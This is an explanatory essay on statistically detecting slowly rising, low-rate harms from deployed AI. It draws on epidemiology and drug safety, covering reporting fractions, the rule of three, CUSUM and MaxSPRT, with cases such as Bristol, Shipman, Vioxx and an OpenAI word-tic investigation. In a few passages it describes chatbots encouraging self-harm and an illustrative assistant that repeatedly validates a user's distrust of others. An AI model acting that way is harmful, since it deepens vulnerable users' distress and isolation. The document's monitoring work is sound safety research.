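# Detecting slowly escalating, low-rate harms from deployed AI

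## What a slow, low-rate harm is and where the delay in noticing it arises

A slow, low-rate harm from an AI system occurs in a very small share of the system's uses, affects people who have no connection with one another, and looks unremarkable in any single case. It can therefore grow more frequent or more serious for months or years before anyone notices the change. Epidemiologists and drug regulators faced this problem long before AI developers did, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

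Suppose a chatbot gives a certain kind of dangerous advice in 1 of every 100,000 conversations. Users hold 10 million conversations a month, so about 100 of them get the advice, and 5 of those 100 complain. A year later, the rate has doubled to 2 in 100,000 and use has tripled to 30 million conversations a month, so about 600 people a month get the advice. If the same 5% complain, the company receives 30 complaints a month, up from 5. The company can't tell from complaints alone whether the chatbot got worse, because complaints would also have risen to 30 if the chatbot had not changed, use had tripled, and a newspaper story had made affected users twice as likely to complain.

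The harm in this example is diffuse, meaning that cases do not pile up anywhere. Food poisoning at a wedding fills one emergency room; a hundred bad conversations spread over forty countries fill none. It is also rare, but only per use, which is compatible with a great many people. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, cite an OpenAI estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for conditions such as psychosis or mania. (That figure counts vulnerable users, whether or not the chatbot did them any harm.)

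The most troublesome property of these harms is probably that each case looks unremarkable on its own, because even a reviewer who reads the right conversation won't notice the harm. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes someone who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the distress, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rule. Over many sessions the assistant keeps validating the same account, and the user finds it harder to consider alternatives. The paper offers this as an illustration and gives no evidence that it happens in any particular system.

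In their scenario, each piece of dangerous advice is complete in a single conversation, and only the rise in its frequency is slow. In the chatbot example, the damage itself builds up slowly over one person's history of use. If such a harm takes fifty conversations to form, harm per conversation is a poor measure and harm per user per month is a better one.

### Escalation: rate, severity and total burden

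Escalation is a sustained rise in the rate, severity or total burden of harm. The rate is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure, and exposure is the amount of use in which the harm could occur, such as conversations held or miles driven. In the chatbot example, the rate doubled. Severity is how bad each event is. It can rise while the rate stays the same, as it would if 100 users a month still got the advice but more of them ended up in hospital. The total burden is all the harm added together, and it can grow without any change in the system if more people use it.

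Rate and burden can even move in opposite directions. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when US users sought support about them. The estimate rose from 2.4 million conversations in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while the number of conversations in which this could have happened rose from about 4 million to about 12 million. The burden therefore grew 1.7 times while the rate fell from roughly 60% to roughly 33%. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, rose from 2 to 12, so anyone watching only the database would have concluded that chatbots were getting much more dangerous. The fall in the rate is uncertain because it depends on extending OpenAI's figures to every other chatbot, and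 the paper's own simulation gave a 59% weight to the combination of growing use and a falling rate.

An average rate can also hide a rise within one group of the population. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest watching for changes in distribution as well as in rate and severity.

### The count identity

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count of incidents mixes three things together. As an equation:

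**recorded count = rate × exposure × reporting fraction**

The reporting fraction is the share of real events that are recorded. Any one of the three factors alone can double the count, as the chatbot's figures show.

| What changes | Rate per 100,000 conversations | Conversations a month | Reporting fraction | Recorded count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 10 million | 5% | 5 |
| The rate doubles | 2 | 10 million | 5% | 10 |
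| Use doubles | 1 | 20 million | 5% | 10 |
| The reporting fraction doubles | 1 | 10 million | 10% | 10 |

The system has become more harmful only in the second row. The factors can also cancel out. If the rate doubles while users get used to the problem and complain half as often, the count stays at 5 despite the rise. The identity also gives only an average. When the average is 5 complaints a month, chance can easily produce a month with 2 and a month with 9 in the same year, so detecting a small rise takes many events.

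*Lesson 5*, a text for epidemiology students from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, lists ways in which reported cases of a disease can jump when the disease has not become more common: publicity sends people with symptoms to the doctor, a laboratory adopts a new test, an office files its December reports in January, or the population grows. When the official definition of AIDS widened in 1993, the graph of reported cases spiked much like the graph of a genuine salmonella outbreak. Health officials usually treat an apparent increase as real until someone proves otherwise, which makes sense for a department with investigators to send. But an AI company or regulator with a sixfold rise in complaints needs the exposure figure and some idea of the reporting fraction before it can tell whether the rise reflects more harm, more use or more reporting.

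### The stages of detection latency

Detection latency is the time from the start of a rise in harm to its recognition as a rise. For disease outbreaks, *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks*, by Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues, proposes dating ten milestones from exposure to intervention so that a health department can see where delays occurred. Six stages are enough for AI harms. Detection latency ends at the fourth stage, but people continue to be harmed during the last two.

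| Stage | What holds it up | What shortens it |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens | Injury may appear long after the use that caused it | Watching for earlier signs |
| Someone notices | The harm leaves no visible trace | Asking users; reading samples of conversations |
| Someone records it | The person affected tells nobody, or has nobody to tell | Reporting channels and legal duties |
| Someone recognises a pattern | Chance variation and changing use mask the rise | More data and better alarm rules |
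| Someone assigns a cause | Other influences act on the same people | Comparison groups; access to the system's internals |
| Someone acts | Other priorities, or doubt about who is responsible | Authority, deadlines and incentives |

The delay in the fourth row of the table is mostly statistical, as is much of the delay in the fifth. The other delays, such as the delay in noticing a harm, depend mainly on people and institutions. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) argues that companies may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects at all, and that detection then depends entirely on reports from the people affected. Some researchers try to shorten the wait by collecting complaints from social media, as in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), but this still can't reveal a harm until somebody decides to post about it.

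In the early stages, some events are missed entirely, and others are noticed late. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and its appearance in a public database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and pass the record on, and the database must then pick it up and accept it as within scope. If each filter let through half of the events that reached it, fewer than 2 in 100 would appear in the database. Slow, subtle and chronic harms probably appear less often than average, because they are the most likely to fail at several filters.

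OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case with an unusually well-documented timeline. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and staff began checking its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words, and they found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175%. The level did not look alarming, and staff did not investigate further at the time. Some months later, GPT-5.4 showed a bigger rise. A second analysis found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", nearly eighty times the rate in other responses. Training for that personality had rewarded metaphors involving creatures. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the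 cause, and it used the words even more often.

The only statistics needed in this story were counts of a word. The rise was obvious once somebody thought to count it, but the company took about four more months to learn the cause. A more sensitive alarm would have saved little of that time. In November the company had no reason to care about the rise, and the same might well be true for a real harm of low severity.

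Faults in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, show another way the last stages can separate. On March 4, 2026, the company lowered the tool's default reasoning effort, and users soon reported that it seemed less intelligent. On March 26, a separate update introduced a bug that made the model forget its earlier reasoning. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and internal tests did not at first reproduce the problems. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause of the bug, and fixed it 15 days after introducing it. The company had lowered the default deliberately and told users about it, but that change still lasted 34 days while the company decided whether the trade-off was a bad one.

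The cause of a harm to a person can be much harder to identify than a software bug. Li and colleagues note that if a user becomes more isolated while talking to an assistant, the assistant may have contributed, the user may have turned to it because of the isolation, or both. Gomez and colleagues found that a single interaction can't show whether a psychological harm would have happened without the AI. Answering that requires comparing many users, and usually only the company has the data to do so.

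Medicines give the clearest evidence of how long the later stages can last. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, a review of drugs that regulators or manufacturers withdrew, found a median of 6 years between the first reported adverse reaction and the first withdrawal, and 3 years for drugs launched after 1960. Drugs whose first report came sooner after launch were not withdrawn sooner after that report, which suggests that faster reporting alone achieves little. The delay can't all be attributed to slow officials, though, because a first report does not establish a pattern, and some of those years must have been spent gathering enough cases to be sure of one.

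### Case definition, baseline and false alarm

To recognise a pattern, someone has to decide what to count, what to compare it with and how large a difference to act on.

A case definition is the written rule that decides whether an event counts as an instance of the harm. CDC's *Lesson 1* contrasts loose rules with strict ones. The loose rule for a suspected case of rubella, "any generalized rash illness of acute onset", will catch nearly every real case, along with measles, chickenpox and drug allergies. An investigator looking for the source of a salmonella outbreak wants a stricter rule that requires laboratory confirmation, and accepts missing some real cases. OpenAI met the same difficulty when it widened its search to other animals, because mentions of raccoons and pigeons were also tics but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Either kind of rule can work for tracking a rise if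 it stays the same throughout. Mengesha and colleagues suggest writing the rule as a question that also fixes the denominator: among these people or conversations, exposed in this way, how many such events occur per month or year?

Some definitions of an AI incident exclude slow harms. The AIAAIC Repository, another public collection of AI incidents, defines an incident as a "sudden" event. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) and *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which both draw on such collections, warn that the collections are unlikely to include harms without a single triggering event. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether one model doing a little damage to a great many people counts as one incident or many.

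The baseline is the rate to expect if nothing has changed. Health departments often take it from the same weeks in earlier years to account for seasonal changes. AI companies can rarely do this because they may replace a model several times a year. But a more recent baseline can hide a slow rise. A rate that doubles over twelve months grows by about 6% a month, so someone who compares each month with the one before sees a rate of 5 complaints rise to 5.3, then 5.6, and notices nothing odd. They would see the doubling if they compared the latest rate with a baseline fixed a year earlier.

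An alarm for a harm that never goes away also needs a baseline. Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing conditions" for ongoing, low-severity harms across large populations, with no clear beginning or end. An alarm that goes off whenever such a harm is present would never stop. They propose borrowing an approach from banks, which expect some fraud and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance.

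A false alarm is an alert raised when the underlying rate has not risen. A lower alert threshold catches real rises sooner but produces more false alarms. Low thresholds set off costly investigations and tie up staff, while high ones may delay detection and response (Buehler et al.). If the chatbot is still at its original rate of 5 complaints a month, a company that investigates at 8 will have a false alarm once or twice a year. If it waits for 15, it will almost never have one, but after a true doubling of the rate, with use unchanged, only about one month in twelve will reach the threshold. Moving the threshold only trades one problem for the other, but better data or a better alarm rule can reduce both. When real rises are very uncommon, most alerts will be false under almost any setting, so a company watching hundreds of possible harms has to plan for false alarms.

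Different kinds of evidence cover different parts of this problem. Incident databases count incidents but don't record how much the systems were used. Self-driving-car records include both crashes and miles driven, and companies' own logs can give a rate for whatever the company chose to look for. Experiments compare users who had a feature with users who did not. Simulations and old records show how quickly an alarm rule would have gone off, and surveys of monitoring practice show who is tracking these harms.

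## How many events it takes to see a small rise

Statisticians can estimate how many events a company needs to distinguish a real rise from chance. The number depends on how many reports arrive in a normal month, how large the rise is, and how often the company will accept a false alarm.

### When nothing has happened yet

Suppose a company reads n conversations and finds no harm in any of them. The true rate could still be above zero. If the harm occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance that n in a row are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians stop taking a rate seriously when it would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate still in play therefore solves

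**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

For large n the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. This approximation is called the rule of three. A company that reads 3,000 conversations and finds no cases can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. To rule out the chatbot's rate of 1 in 100,000, it would have to read 300,000 conversations without finding a case. The same arithmetic gives the number of miles self-driving cars must drive without a death to show that their death rate is below a chosen limit.

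*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero, provided that n exceeded 30. Hanley and Lippman-Hand had explained it to doctors in 1983 using the example of a dye for X-ray imaging. The old dye caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one had caused none in its first 167. Three divided by 167 is 1.8%, so the new dye could still have been twelve times as dangerous as the old. If the two were equally dangerous, there would have been a 78% chance of seeing no serious reactions in 167 patients.

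The 3/n figure is an upper limit and a poor best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) reworks the dye example by starting from what doctors already knew. It takes the old dye's risk as the expected value for the new one and assumes a 95% chance that the new risk is less than five times as high. After 167 clean cases, its upper limit is 0.11% instead of 1.8%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* (Quigley, Revie and Dawson) suggests 0.4/n when someone needs a single number. Both approaches are reasonable for choosing between two dyes. But a new AI product often has no comparable predecessor to start from, and someone worried about missed harm wants to know how high the risk could be, so 3/n is probably the better figure to watch.

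A lack of user complaints is weaker evidence that harm is rare than reading the conversations and finding no harm. If 5% of affected users complain, no complaints in n conversations only limits the rate of harm to about 60/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, reports that regulators' guidance tells companies to use the rule of three to classify how common a side effect is when it turns up only after a drug goes on sale. According to the review, the guidance advises against using the rate of voluntary reports for this.

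### What a month of reports is worth

When many people each have a small and independent chance of harm, the monthly count of reports follows a Poisson distribution. If the average is a, the probability of exactly k reports is e⁻ᵃaᵏ/k!, and most months fall within about √a of the average. With an average of 10, most months have between 7 and 13 reports, but about one month in twelve has 15 or more with no change in the underlying rate. If the average rises to 15, about one month in eight still has 10 or fewer, so a single month's count is weak evidence of whether the rate has risen.

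Several months together can settle a good deal. Dividing the Poisson probability of k reports at a raised rate b by the probability at the old rate a gives (b/a)ᵏe⁻⁽ᵇ⁻ᵃ⁾, which measures how strongly that month favours a rise. Months multiply, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum. A month with k reports then contributes k ln(b/a) − (b − a), which is negative when k is low. After a real rise k averages b, so the average contribution is

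**information per month = b ln(b/a) − (b − a)**

For a rise from 10 reports a month to 15, this is 15 × 0.405 − 5, or 1.08. An average month after the rise therefore multiplies the odds that there was a rise by about three.

For a small rise from a to b, the information is roughly (b − a)²/2a. Halving the rise leaves about a quarter of the information, so small rises are much harder to see than large ones.

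Reports that arrive in clusters carry less information than you would calculate from the formula. If a newspaper story prompts thirty people to complain in the same week, their complaints are closer to one piece of evidence than to thirty.

### The shortest achievable delay

Gary Lorden, a mathematician at Caltech, worked out how fast any alarm rule could be. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, trace much of his early work on the subject to collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Lorden fixed the average time between false alarms and looked for the rule with the shortest average delay, counting from the least favourable moment for the change to begin. For a sudden, lasting change, the answer is

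**best achievable delay ≈ ln(time between false alarms) / information per month**

Lorden showed that CUSUM, a running total of evidence that resets to zero whenever it would go negative, reaches this delay as false alarms become very rare. George Moustakides later proved that no rule does better than CUSUM by Lorden's measure at any false-alarm rate.

Suppose the company in the example accepts one false alarm in ten years, or 120 months. It must then wait for evidence of roughly 120 to 1. Each month triples the evidence, so four months give 81 to 1 and five give 243 to 1. The formula gives a delay of 4.79/1.08, or about 4.4 months. By then the company will have received about 66 reports, about 22 more than at the old rate.

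The formula is a first-order approximation. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) gives a closer one that subtracts a constant from the logarithm. Leaving out that constant matters most when each month provides little information. The last column below uses a standard refinement that treats the running total of evidence as a continuous random walk.

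| Average reports a month | Information per month | Delay by the formula (months) | Refined delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rising to 20 | 3.86 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 10 rising to 15 | 1.08 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| 10 rising to 12 | 0.19 | 25 | 12 |
| 1 rising to 1.5 | 0.11 | 44 | 16 |

These delays are averages for a rule designed with both the old and new rates known, and real monitors do worse. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applied the formula to the moment a language model starts making things up in the middle of an answer. The formula gave a delay of 1.3 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) with one false alarm per 100 tokens. The best detectors caught the start of a fabrication less than a third of the time, and took 11 to 13 tokens when they did. Itkin attributes most of the gap to the detectors' scores, which captured less than a quarter of the information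 in the data.

Field results also show that small rises are much harder to detect than large ones. *Epidemic surveillance in a low resource setting* evaluated the Solomon Islands' disease-warning system and found that its alarm rule detected 11.8% of the outbreaks that caused a small increase in patients and 40.5% of those that caused a very large one.

### When most events go unreported

If only a tenth of events reach the record, the company's recorded average rises from 1 report a month to 1.5. Every term in the information formula shrinks tenfold, so the calculated delay grows from 4.4 months to 44.

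The 44-month delay overstates how much losing nine reports in ten slows detection. Ten months of the thin record hold exactly as much information as one month of the full record, so a company could run the same alarm rule on ten-month blocks. Requiring the same amount of evidence before an alarm would make the delay ten times as long as with the full record, at 35 months, but false alarms would also be ten times as rare, at one a century. If the company kept the original rate of one false alarm every ten years, it could lower the threshold and cut the delay to about 16 months, nearly five times the delay with the full record.

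Recording only one event in ten is common. *Dengue disease surveillance*, a review of studies from several countries, includes estimates that true cases outnumbered recorded ones by 8.7 to 1 in Thailand and 9.1 to 1 in Cambodia. For hospital patients, the ratios were 2.6 to 1 and 1.4 to 1. Counting only severe cases therefore gives a more complete record, but of far fewer events, and the added completeness may not make up for the smaller count.

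Poor reporting also makes the delay less predictable. *Modelling the Impact of Reporting Rates on Outbreak Detection* simulated livestock epidemics a thousand times at each of several reporting rates. As farmers reported less, first detection came later and its timing varied more. An average delay of 16 months likewise includes, by chance, some delays of a few months and some of several years.

### A rise that creeps

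So far we have assumed that the rate jumps overnight. If it instead grows by 3% a month from 10, the early months give a monitor almost no useful information, because an average of 10.3 is hard to tell from an average of 10. Liang and colleagues extended Lorden's result to changes of this kind. The amount of information now differs from month to month, and the best achievable delay is roughly the time these amounts take to add up to the same total as before, here ln(120), or 4.79.

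| Months since the rise began | Average reports a month | Information added that month | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.9 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 11.9 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| 9 | 13.0 | 0.42 | 1.44 |
| 12 | 14.3 | 0.80 | 3.43 |
| 14 | 15.1 | 1.13 | 5.52 |

The total passes 4.79 in the fourteenth month, when the rate is 50% higher than at the start. The first six months provide less than a tenth of the evidence. About 36 extra reports arrive before the alarm, compared with 22 for the sudden jump, even though the jump looks worse on a graph.

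Fourteen months is also optimistic because it assumes a detection rule built around the exact growth curve, which nobody knows in advance. Liang and colleagues show that a rule that searches over a range of possible growth rates can match the delay of one designed for the right rate, in the limit of very rare false alarms, but it has to store past observations and recheck them as new ones arrive.

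If a rise in the rate fades quickly enough, each month of data adds less information than the last, and the total may never reach the threshold for detection.

### The baseline that follows the rise

Everything above assumes the old rate is known. In practice someone has to estimate it, often from the most recent data. *Outbreak detection algorithms for seasonal disease data* tested rules with rolling baselines of two, four and eight weeks on an Australian mosquito-borne disease. Rules like these work well for outbreaks that grow sharply within days. They also adjust to the seasons without a seasonal model.

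A rolling baseline absorbs a slow rise, so it can hide the rise much as comparing each month with the one before does. At 3% growth a month, the latest month is always about 6% above the average of the previous three, and about 21% above the average of the previous twelve. A three-month baseline is little better at detecting a sudden jump, because it catches up completely after three months and even the best possible rule needs 3.5 months on average to detect the jump. Some of the Australian rules left a one-week gap between the baseline and the week under test, which keeps the newest cases out of the baseline, but the gap would have to be many months long to work for a rise lasting years.

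The alternative, a fixed reference period, also has drawbacks. The company has to wait for the period to end, and any error in its average is permanent. Twelve months at 10 reports a month give 120 reports, with a chance error of about 9%. Three months give 30 reports, with an error of about 18%. If those three months average 8 reports instead of 10, ordinary months will look like a 25% rise and set off false alarms for years. If they average 12, a real rise from 10 to 15 will look like 25% instead of 50%.

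A fixed reference also goes out of date. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, points to work on groups of AI agents, where fixed baselines may be inadequate because the agents learn and drift. The model may also be retired before a twelve-month reference is complete.

The harm may already be present when the reference period begins. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, had three language models keep track of quantities such as budgets and stock levels over 100 turns of conversation. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even in conversations where the questions never got harder. Those conversations were meant to define normal performance, but because they deteriorated from the first turn, Şenol could not find an accuracy threshold that kept false alarms to 5% in most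 of the set-ups tested. Similarly, if a chatbot has been harmful since launch, its monitor will treat the harm as normal.

Some systems can use a reference set from outside the monitored stream. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) compare each new text or image with a fixed set collected before the change, and find that as few as 30 items keep false alarms under control. This is encouraging for detecting changes that affect a large share of outputs, such as a shift in writing style. It is much less useful for a harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, because a reference set of 30 conversations will almost certainly contain no case.

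### Pooling products, and what it can bury

Pooling records is the easiest way to get more events. Suppose a company has ten products with 1 report a month each, and the rate rises by half in all of them. By the first-order formula, detecting the rise takes 44 months with one product's record and 4.4 months with the pooled record. In Şenol's experiment, the smallest detectable drop in accuracy shrank with the square root of the number of conversations pooled. In his simulations, it was about 50 percentage points for a single conversation, 20 for six and 10 for eighteen. Pooling also left him only two groups of unchanged conversations per model for checking false alarms. By the exact version of the rule of three, no alarms in two groups is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 78%.

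Suppose that reports triple in one product and stay level in the other nine. In the pooled record, the average rises from 10 to 12, and the formula gives 25 months to detect the change. In the affected product's own record, the average rises from 1 to 3, which takes under 4 months to detect. Detection is also slower when a harm falls on teenagers, or on speakers of one language, and the company watches only the total. Xie therefore includes subgroup error rates among the quantities worth monitoring. By the rule of three, observing no harm among 3,000 users limits the overall rate to about 1 in 1,000, but if only 150 of those users were teenagers, the rate among teenagers could be as high as 1 in 50.

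Watching the ten products separately gives ten chances of a false alarm. To keep the overall rate at one false alarm in ten years, each product's alarm must go off falsely only once in a hundred years, which lengthens the delay in detecting the tripled product from 3.7 months to 5.5. A company can also run both kinds of alarm and split the allowance of false alarms between them. The pooled alarm then takes 5.1 months to catch the general rise, and the separate alarm takes 6 months to catch the tripling. The extra delay seems small for covering both cases, but the company has to identify the right subgroups in advance, and every further way of dividing the users lengthens the delay.

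### The cheapest way to shorten the delay

Accepting more false alarms takes no work to set up, but it brings little benefit. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that with CUSUM, the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows only in proportion to it. In the 10-to-15 example, going from one false alarm in ten years to one a year shortens the delay from 4.4 months to 2.3, but gives the company ten times as many pointless investigations. Reducing false alarms to one a century makes more sense, since it adds only about two months of delay.

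The alarm takes about the same number of reports to trigger at any level of use, so doubling use halves the delay but leaves about as many people harmed by the time it triggers. Exposing more people to a possible harm in order to measure it sooner therefore wouldn't spare anyone, and it would be wrong for a company to do so.

A higher reporting fraction shortens the delay without adding to the harm, and it is usually the easiest thing to improve, at least when it starts low. Raising it from 10% to 20% cuts the formula's delay from 44 months to 22, or from 16 to 11 with the refinement. Raising it from 50% to 60% saves only a month or two, and the livestock simulations showed similar diminishing returns. If a company with a 10% reporting fraction tried to match the full record's 3.5-month delay only by tolerating more false alarms, it would have to accept one roughly every eight months.

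Better reporting also raises the count, so a company that adds a complaint button has to start a new reference period afterwards. It can avoid this by reading a random sample of conversations, because it chooses what share to read and can keep that share constant. This works only if the readers recognise the harm equally well from year to year.

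## Sequential alarms tested on past records and simulated streams

A company with a steady stream of reports still needs a rule for deciding when their number has risen enough to investigate. Factories and drug-safety monitors have used such rules for decades. Researchers have also tested them on old records of now undisputed harms to see how much sooner they could have triggered an alarm.

### CUSUM, month by month

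CUSUM's running total of evidence, S, changes with each month's count of reports, x, and never falls below zero:

**S = max(0, previous S + x ln(b/a) − (b − a))**

Here a is the old monthly average and b is the raised average the company wants to catch. With a = 10 and b = 15, the evidence from a month with x reports is 0.405x − 5, so the total rises in months with 13 or more reports and falls otherwise. An alarm threshold of ln 120, or 4.79, guarantees an average of at least 120 months between false alarms.

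| Month | Reports | Evidence that month | Running total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | −1.35 | 0 |
| 3 | 14 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.49 | 2.16 |
| 5 | 13 | 0.27 | 2.43 |
| 6 | 17 | 1.89 | 4.33 |
| 7 | 15 | 1.08 | 5.41 |

CUSUM raises the alarm in month seven. A simpler and very common rule raises an alarm only when a single month is more than three standard deviations above the average, here about 19.5 reports. No month came close to that, but months three to seven together brought 75 reports, where the old rate would have brought about 50. At the old rate, the chance of so many reports in any given five months is less than 1 in 1,000. The three-sigma rule would take eight months on average to catch a rise to 15 reports a month. CUSUM also gives a rough date for the start of the rise, because its total was last at zero at the end of month two.

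The reset matters because it keeps a long quiet period from delaying a later alarm. At the old rate, an average month adds −0.95 to the total. Without the reset, five quiet years would leave the total at about −57, and it would take more than four years of raised counts to get back to zero.

CUSUM assumes that the company knows a, that reports arrive independently, and that use stays level. If use doubles, the company has to double both a and b. With this b, if the true average rises only to 12, a month's evidence averages −0.13, so the total tends to fall back towards zero and an alarm depends on a chance run of high months. A company worried about small rises has to pick a smaller b and accept a slower response to large ones.

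### Tests that count from launch

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, adds up the same monthly evidence but never resets. The test ends when the total crosses one of two thresholds, the upper indicating that the rate is b and the lower that it is a. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real rise, the thresholds are about 2.77 and −1.56. With the counts in the table, the total would have been −1.89 after two months, so the company would have declared the product safe and stopped looking just before the reports rose. Wald's test works well for checking whether a new product is worse than an old one, but poorly for watching for a product that gets worse later.

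It also requires a value for b, which is hard to choose for a new vaccine. Martin Kulldorff and colleagues removed that requirement with the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT, which uses whichever raised rate fits the data best so far. If O is the number of events observed since monitoring began and E is the number expected,

**score = O ln(O/E) − (O − E)**

and the score is zero whenever O is no larger than E. Picking the best-fitting rate every month gives chance more room to produce a high score, so the threshold has to allow for it. Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, describe a way to set it by simulation. Analysts generate a great many histories in which nothing is wrong, note the highest score in each, and choose a threshold that only 5% of those histories exceed.

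This version assumes that analysts know E exactly and have fixed the number of looks in advance. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out another assumption, usually unstated, that data used in an earlier test will not change afterwards. An AI company would violate this assumption if it ran an improved classifier over last year's conversations. Because MaxSPRT measures the excess since launch, a long period without any excess makes it slower to detect a later rise. If reports jumped to 15 a month after five years at 10, the MaxSPRT score would take about 16 months to reach 4, while CUSUM would take four or five months to reach its own threshold.

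### Betting against "no change"

Monitoring staff sometimes check the data more often when they are worried, or stop when a result looks convincing, which invalidates an ordinary statistical test. Testing accumulating data ten times, each time with a nominal 5% chance of error, gives roughly a 19% chance of at least one false alarm.

E-detectors avoid the problem by measuring evidence as the winnings from imaginary bets. Suppose the company bets one dollar each month that the rate has risen, and leaves all its earlier bets running. Each month it multiplies the value of every bet by the probability of that month's count at the raised rate divided by its probability at the old rate. If the rate hasn't changed, the bets are fair and none grows on average. The expected total then equals the number of dollars staked, which rises by one a month, so the total takes at least 120 months on average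 to reach $120. That guarantee holds whether the company checks the total every hour or once a year.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, extended the idea to data whose exact distribution is unknown. The method can handle a harm score between 0 and 1, for instance, given a limit on the average score before the change. CUSUM is a special case in which the company watches only its most successful bet. If the company doesn't know how large a rise to expect, it can split each dollar among several bets designed for different rises, and *Sequential change-point detection* explains that such a mixture still controls false alarms. Splitting the stake ten ways reduces the evidence by at most ln 10, or 2.3 units, which delays the alarm by up to about two months in the 10-to-15 example. The method still assumes a correct limit on the old rate.

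### Reports with no denominator

Drug regulators often receive reports of side effects without knowing how many people took the drug. Disproportionality analysis avoids the need for that number by comparing the share of a drug's reports that mention a side effect with the share for other drugs. If heart attacks make up 1% of the reports for other drugs and 50 of the 1,000 reports for a new one, the new drug has five times as many heart attack reports as expected. If the drug's sales double, all its reports should double too, so the ratio should stay the same.

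Ratios based on very small counts are unreliable, since a single report where 0.1 was expected gives a ratio of 10. Analysts therefore pull such ratios towards the average for all drugs, and typically raise an alarm only when the low end of the ratio's plausible range exceeds 2.

The method assumes that people report this harm from this drug about as readily as they report other harms. This assumption fails when nobody suspects the drug, or when news coverage has just led people to suspect it. The method also misses a drug that raises every kind of complaint equally. A chatbot company that compared the mix of complaints across its products would have the same problems.

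### Bristol and Shipman

Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, tested sequential alarms on three sets of past British medical records. The first covered babies who had heart surgery between 1984 and 1995 at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, where too many had died. The second covered Harold Shipman's patients aged 65 and over between 1979 and 1997. Shipman was a family doctor who murdered more than 200 people. The third covered adults treated by a team of London heart surgeons.

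They used a version of Wald's test that adjusts for how ill each patient was. In a test for doubled odds of death, a death adds 0.60 to the total if the patient's expected risk was 10%, but only 0.29 if it was 50%. Surgeons therefore don't set off the alarm just by taking hard cases. An AI company could make the same kind of adjustment when the mix of people using its chatbot changes.

With thresholds that Spiegelhalter and colleagues considered reasonable, the Bristol alarm could have sounded once the 1991 national register of heart surgery was published. That would have been at most about three years before the hospital called in outside experts in early 1995. The Bristol records went back to 1984, but the timing suggests that an earlier alarm would have needed a national death rate to compare them with.

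The same statistical test would have raised an alarm for Shipman in either 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and comparison group. Those dates are thirteen years and one year before police arrested him in September 1998. Fine-tuning the threshold could not have changed the timing nearly as much. The test raised no alarm for the London surgeons, who had not been involved in a scandal.

### Vioxx

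Merck launched the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) in May 1999 and withdrew it in September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. By then more than 80 million people had taken it.

Brown and colleagues (2007), in *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks*, ran MaxSPRT on old insurance claims from nine American health plans. The claims covered about eight million people over six years, according to *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*. The test looked for five well-established side effects, including heart attacks from Vioxx, and two negative controls, which were effects the drugs were not thought to cause. It detected four of the five side effects between 13 and 39 months after monitoring began, and raised no alarm for the controls. If monitoring had started when Vioxx launched, even a 39-month delay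 would have put the alarm in August 2002, two years before the drug was withdrawn.

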